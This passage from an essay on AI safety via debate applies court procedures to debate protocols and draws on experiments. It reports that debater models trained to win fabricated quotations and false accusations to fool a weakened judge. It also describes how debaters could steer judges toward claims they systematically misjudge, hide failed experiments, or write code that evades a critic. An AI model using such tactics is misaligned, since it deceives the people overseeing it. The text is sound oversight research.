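The tasks may also have been too simple to need a long exchange. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, and a judge that can run the program on that input doesn't need further argument.

### Debates that never get deeper

This last explanation would make the null results for rebuttals consistent with the theory behind debate. In the complexity argument of Irving and colleagues, each added turn lets the judge settle harder questions. The theory does not predict that a second round will help when one criticism is enough to settle the question.

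I think the objection is right about the theory but too favorable to the experiments' designs, because some of these disputes could have been argued in more depth.

 

In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues' debaters gave free-form speeches, and no rule required them to narrow the dispute. If both sides had been required to state the counter's value after every step, they would soon have found the first step where they disagreed, and the judge could have checked that one line.

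Their experiment therefore shows that more speeches add little, but it doesn't show whether more depth would help. A fair test would use questions whose refutations take a known number of steps, a judge that can reliably check only one step, and rules that force the debaters to narrow their disagreement. If the theory is right, the benefit of extra rounds should grow with the number of steps.

### Rebuttals during training

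Verdicts at test time also do not measure how useful debate is in training, as Elasky and colleagues stress. A speech that changes no verdict may still have influenced what the other side was willing to claim.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. In the one-turn version, the debaters never replied to each other, so a debate looked the same as two consultants arguing for opposite answers. Yet judges were more accurate with models trained as debaters than with models trained as consultants. Competing against a rival in training had made the speeches more informative even without rebuttals, a benefit that comparing debate formats at test time can miss.

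Whether rebuttals add anything to the first criticism may depend on how honest the critic is. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about Elasky and colleagues' results, objected that their format was a grader with extra steps, not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. They had instructed both participants that they could win together, so the critic had little reason to invent flaws, which left the proposer few false criticisms to rebut.

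Critics trained to win do invent flaws. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes experiments in which a Google DeepMind team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. Bob, the critic, learned to make up quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its verdicts stayed reliable for longer. Her solutions also became more accurate, nearly as accurate as those from training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, letting her reply showed no advantage in preliminary runs.

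This is the best evidence that a rebuttal can be useful, and it comes from a judge that could seldom solve the problems alone. It doesn't show that the debaters argued well, though. Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations against Bob, and Bob kept bluffing even though Alice could answer him.

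## Which court rules could improve debate protocols?

Many court rules exist because arguments can mislead a judge. Debate protocols could include some of these rules, and a few would be easier to enforce on AI debaters than on lawyers.

### A burden of proof

When a trial ends without either side having proved much, the court still has to decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses. Criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil courts do because most people think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

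The same reasoning gives a threshold for AI debate. Let *c*₁ be the cost of accepting a false claim and *c*₂ the cost of rejecting a true one. If a claim has probability *p* of being true, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*c*₁ on average and rejecting it costs *pc*₂. Accepting is cheaper only if

*p* > *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad, it is 0.8.

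AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues tested 20 combinations of models and formats, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the judge's errors were of this kind. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones about equally often, so a stricter threshold would make it reject more right answers.

The threshold works only if the judge's stated probabilities are accurate. Carro and colleagues looked at the verdicts that people gave with at least 85% confidence, which made up 28% of the total, and found that 75% of them were right. A supervisor who needs a probability of 0.8 could not rely on these verdicts, even though the judges were at least 85% confident in each one. The supervisor should therefore apply the threshold to how often such verdicts have turned out to be right, rather than to the judge's stated confidence.

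A burden of proof also prevents a debater from winning just because the opponent argued badly. If both sides argue poorly, catching one in a lie is little evidence that the other's answer is correct, so the judge can leave the question open. Michael and colleagues argue that debate would still be useful if it could not settle some questions, as long as judges were not confidently wrong about them.

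If training used a strict threshold, a true answer that fell just short would earn no reward. The developer could instead use the judge's probability as the reward, and apply the threshold only when deciding whether to act on an answer.

### Keeping misleading arguments from the judge

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has compared AI debate with the law of evidence, since both concern high-stakes arguments before fallible human judges. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court admits relevant evidence unless a rule excludes it, and evidence is relevant if it makes an important fact even slightly more or less probable. Most of evidence law consists of exceptions, such as Rule 403, which lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. O'Keefe suggests training AI debaters not to use kinds of argument that courts have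 found harmful, or having a mediator remove them before the judge reads the debate.

One objection is that these rules serve purposes besides finding the truth, and that the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replies that truth is the stated aim of the rules and explains most of the exceptions. AI debate has no reason to copy rules that clearly serve other ends, such as the privilege that keeps conversations between lawyers and clients secret. But only experiments can show whether the remaining rules exclude the right things.

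Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether misleading styles of argument sway people. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four styles:

- **Anchoring**, which exploits the pull of whatever the judge heard first.
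- **Fallacies**, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** that added no information.
- **Verbosity**, including an extra supporting reason.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The styles moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. For example, if 60% of people would otherwise have picked the culprit, about 69% would pick the culprit if the honest side used such a style, and about 51% if the dishonest side did.

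This is good evidence that style matters, but weaker evidence for banning any particular style. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant alone. The team also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none in the opposite direction. That selection may be realistic, since a debater trained to win would also select for effective tricks.

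A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same when the manipulation was added, so no opponent pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon in plain words. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a mediator would protect judges better than an opponent who was free to object.

A mediator would also make mistakes. A technical term that looks like empty jargon may be the only precise way to explain an error, and removing it would hurt the honest side. This risk is lower for rules that software can enforce without understanding the argument, such as word limits and automatic quotation checks. Debate experiments already use both.

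### A duty to disclose unfavourable evidence

Courts try to stop parties from hiding evidence by letting each side demand documents from the other before trial. The judge Marvin Frankel wanted lawyers to volunteer damaging evidence as well. Such a duty is hard to enforce because the lawyer who has to disclose a document may be the only one who knows it exists.

An AI developer doesn't need to rely as much on the debater's honesty, because software can record every experiment the debater runs, including those it leaves out of its report, and give the record to its opponent. The judge doesn't have to read the record, because the opponent has a reason to find the failures in it and can quote them.

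The evidence for this rule is indirect. In laboratory disputes about a hidden fact, adversarial procedure did better when the deserving party had a clue, and a log would supply many clues. But those disputes were between people, and the hidden fact was a single item. A failure recorded in a log of several million lines could be almost as hard to find as one kept secret, unless the opponent has enough computing power to search the log.

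Training might also teach debaters to avoid leaving evidence in the log. For example, an agent could skip an experiment it expects to fail. The opponent could then ask why an obvious experiment is missing, or run it.

### A guaranteed answer after an attack

Re-examination can repair some of the damage that cross-examination does to honest witnesses. The equivalent in AI debate is letting the proposer reply after the critic.

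How much a reply helps depends on how often the critic misleads the judge. Elasky and colleagues found made-up objections in only about 1% of the puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of the programming debates, so a reply had little to correct. Replies helped more when the Google DeepMind team trained critics to win and weakened the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the weak judge's reliability with a reply declined about as slowly as the normal judge's did without one, though from a lower starting point.

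Replies also increase the compute a debate needs, so a protocol could let the proposer reply only when the critic has objected. The proposer would then have the last word, which is a risk with a judge as easily swayed as Qwen3-4B.

### Neutral experts and judges who investigate

German courts appoint their own experts, which avoids the false balance between two hired experts. A debate protocol could similarly include asking 20 models with no assigned side and telling the judge how many support each side.

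But this would bring back the problem that debate is supposed to solve, because the judge would be trusting AI advisers whose work it cannot check. Models trained on similar data might also make the same mistakes. A neutral expert is more useful if its answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when it runs a program on a disputed input or looks up whether a quotation is genuine.

Judges can also investigate for themselves. The AI judges that benefited from a critic were those that checked the criticism, and in the laboratory disputes an active referee did better when the deserving party had no clue to the hidden fact. But a judge that investigates alone can go wrong in the way Fuller feared. Elasky and colleagues describe judges that saw a puzzle answer without any arguments, worked out an incorrect rule and rejected the right answer. A judge with access to tools should therefore investigate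 after hearing the critic, when it has a specific claim to test.

### Juries and systematic errors

A jury protects a defendant from one person's prejudices. The case for juries in AI debate depends on whether judges' errors are random or systematic.

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and its errors are random. Asking it each question 11 times and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy to 92%. But if the judge is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the other 30%, accuracy stays at 70% however many times we ask. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats robustness to systematic error as a separate requirement from robustness to noise, since enough repetition can remove noise.

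Debate can make a judge's systematic errors worse, because debaters influence which question the judge finally answers. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. The outcome therefore depends on how accurate the judge is on the worst claim a debater can steer the debate to, rather than on the judge's average accuracy.

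For example, suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can end the debate on any of 100 unrelated claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Voudouris and colleagues argue that diverse juries may reduce the danger. If three judges are each wrong about 1% of claims and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong about only 0.03%. The dishonest debater's chance of finding a claim that the majority gets wrong then falls to about 3%, but it stays at 63% if all three judges have the same weaknesses.

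AI judges are much closer to the second case. *SLMJury* gives a formula for how much a panel reduces the variance of its members' errors. Where *K* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, a panel is worth

*K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 judges on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels of MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, three judges are worth 1.03 independent ones, and seven are worth 1.04. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have done.

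*SLMJury* (2026) compares all ten possible juries of three drawn from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single model (89.55%), which cost a third as much. The models did ordinary grading tasks with no adversary, so the results don't show whether a jury makes it harder to find a claim that fools every juror. The panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment don't test this either, because the debaters had to defend fixed statements.

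If a developer does use a jury, it matters what the jurors see and how their scores are combined. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024) has jurors independently assess an anonymised transcript, so they cannot favour a debater by name. *RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge can distort a simple average of scores without limit, and proposes robust estimates that tolerate corruption of up to half the jury. The median is a familiar robust estimate. If three judges score an answer 6, 7 and 100, the average is about 38 but the median is 7.

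A unanimous verdict is weak evidence when the same trick could have fooled every judge. *When consensus acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. The usual theory of juries assumes that judges are independent, so each extra vote for guilt makes guilt more likely. But if someone may have taken control of the whole court, a unanimous vote can be more suspicious than a divided one. A developer could send a sample of unanimous verdicts to a person for review, rather than rejecting them all.

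### How little the judge has to read

Each additional juror makes a verdict more expensive, and human jurors cost more than AI jurors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge could read and still reach the right verdict. They define a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly whenever the honest debater plays well.

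They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. As in doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step, here the output of every gate, and Bob may name one mistake. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then reads that gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it.

If the circuit has *s* gates, Bob needs log₂ *s* bits to name one, and the judge reads three more:

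bits read ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

This comes to 23 bits for a calculation with a million gates and 43 bits for one with a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to essentially every question in PSPACE. In their version, Alice writes out the judge's own reasoning about a longer debate, so that Bob can challenge one step of it. The number of bits then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

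Under any protocol, a judge must read at least 20 bits to decide a million-bit question in which every bit matters. A judge who reads only 19, choosing each based on what the earlier ones showed, has about half a million places to look, so some bits could never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose at random where to look could lower this minimum by at most about three bits. The bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give is higher than 20 when the calculation is long, so it doesn't support their conclusion that reading about 20 bits is enough for a million-bit question, however complex it is.

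The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort. Software can follow Bob's pointer, leaving a person one step to check. Checking takes a moment if the step is a logical operation, but it could take a day if the step is a judgement about whether a medical study was well designed. The theory also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure is fully visible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker debaters and opaque AI judges as open problems.

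A judge who reads only the disputed step will reach the wrong verdict if they get that step wrong. But reading so little also makes a jury practical, because three people who each check one step do far less work than one person who checks the whole calculation.

### Recording the judge's first view

Conferences can count how many scores change after a rebuttal because reviewers submit their scores before reading it. A debate protocol should also record the judge's view before the debate. Otherwise, nobody can tell how often the debate corrected a wrong view and how often it changed a right one.

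Asking judges for their view before a debate might make them less willing to change it. The peer-review trial of anchoring found no sign of this, but it could have missed a small effect. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more from it, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that stating an opinion made the more confident judges stubborn, because they may have been confident already.

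A comparison with judges who give no first view could settle the question, but it would need about 1,500 judges in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference when accuracy is around 60%.

AI judges can avoid the problem if one copy gives the first view and a new copy, with no record of that view, reads the debate. Asking human judges for a probability instead of a verdict should help, because they can then adjust their view slightly without admitting a mistake. The debaters shouldn't see the judge's initial answer, since they might argue for what the judge already believes.

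### A protocol for checking one program

Suppose an AI system has written a program that calculates how long a meeting room is in use each day, counting overlapping bookings only once. A developer wants to know whether it is correct. The better-supported rules fit together as follows:

1. The developer decides that accepting a faulty program is four times as bad as rejecting a working one. This sets the threshold at 0.8.
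2. Software gives a critic the program and a log of every test that the proposer ran.
3. One copy of the judge reads the program and states a probability that it is correct. Neither the debaters nor the later judges see this.
4. The critic either agrees that the program is correct or names one input, the output it should give and the output it does give, in at most 100 words.
5. Software runs the program on that input. If the critic misreported the output, the objection fails.
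6. Otherwise, the proposer may reply once.
7. Three judges who have not seen one another's views decide what the output should be. If most of them agree with the critic, the developer rejects the program.
8. If no objection succeeds, the developer accepts the program only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct.

Suppose the critic names a day with two bookings, one from 9 to 12 and one from 10 to 11. It claims that the program gives two hours instead of three. Software confirms the two hours. The judges then only have to decide how long the room was in use, which they can do without reading any code. (The program had replaced the end of the first booking with the end of the second, although the second ended earlier.)

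When the critic finds nothing, the developer has to know how good the critic is. Suppose that 75% of programs work, that no working program is rejected by mistake, and that the critic exposes a share *x* of the faulty ones. The probability that a program works if it survives is

0.75/(0.75 + 0.25(1 − *x*))

If a critic that exposes 80% of faulty programs stays silent, the probability that the program is correct rises to 94%. If the critic exposes only 20%, its silence raises the probability to 79%, just below the threshold. The critic has to expose more than a quarter of faulty programs before its silence justifies accepting a program, or 84% if the threshold is 95%.

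The developer can estimate *x* by giving the critic programs with known faults. If the proposer trains against the critic, the developer should repeat the measurement, because the proposer may learn to write programs that fail only on inputs the critic seldom tries. The critic isn't worth using if the first views recorded in step 3 show that the judge alone would have rejected nearly all the same programs.

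This protocol suits programs because one input can prove a fault and software can run the test. It would not settle whether the code is easy to maintain, because judges would have to weigh many small considerations and step 5 would have no test to run.
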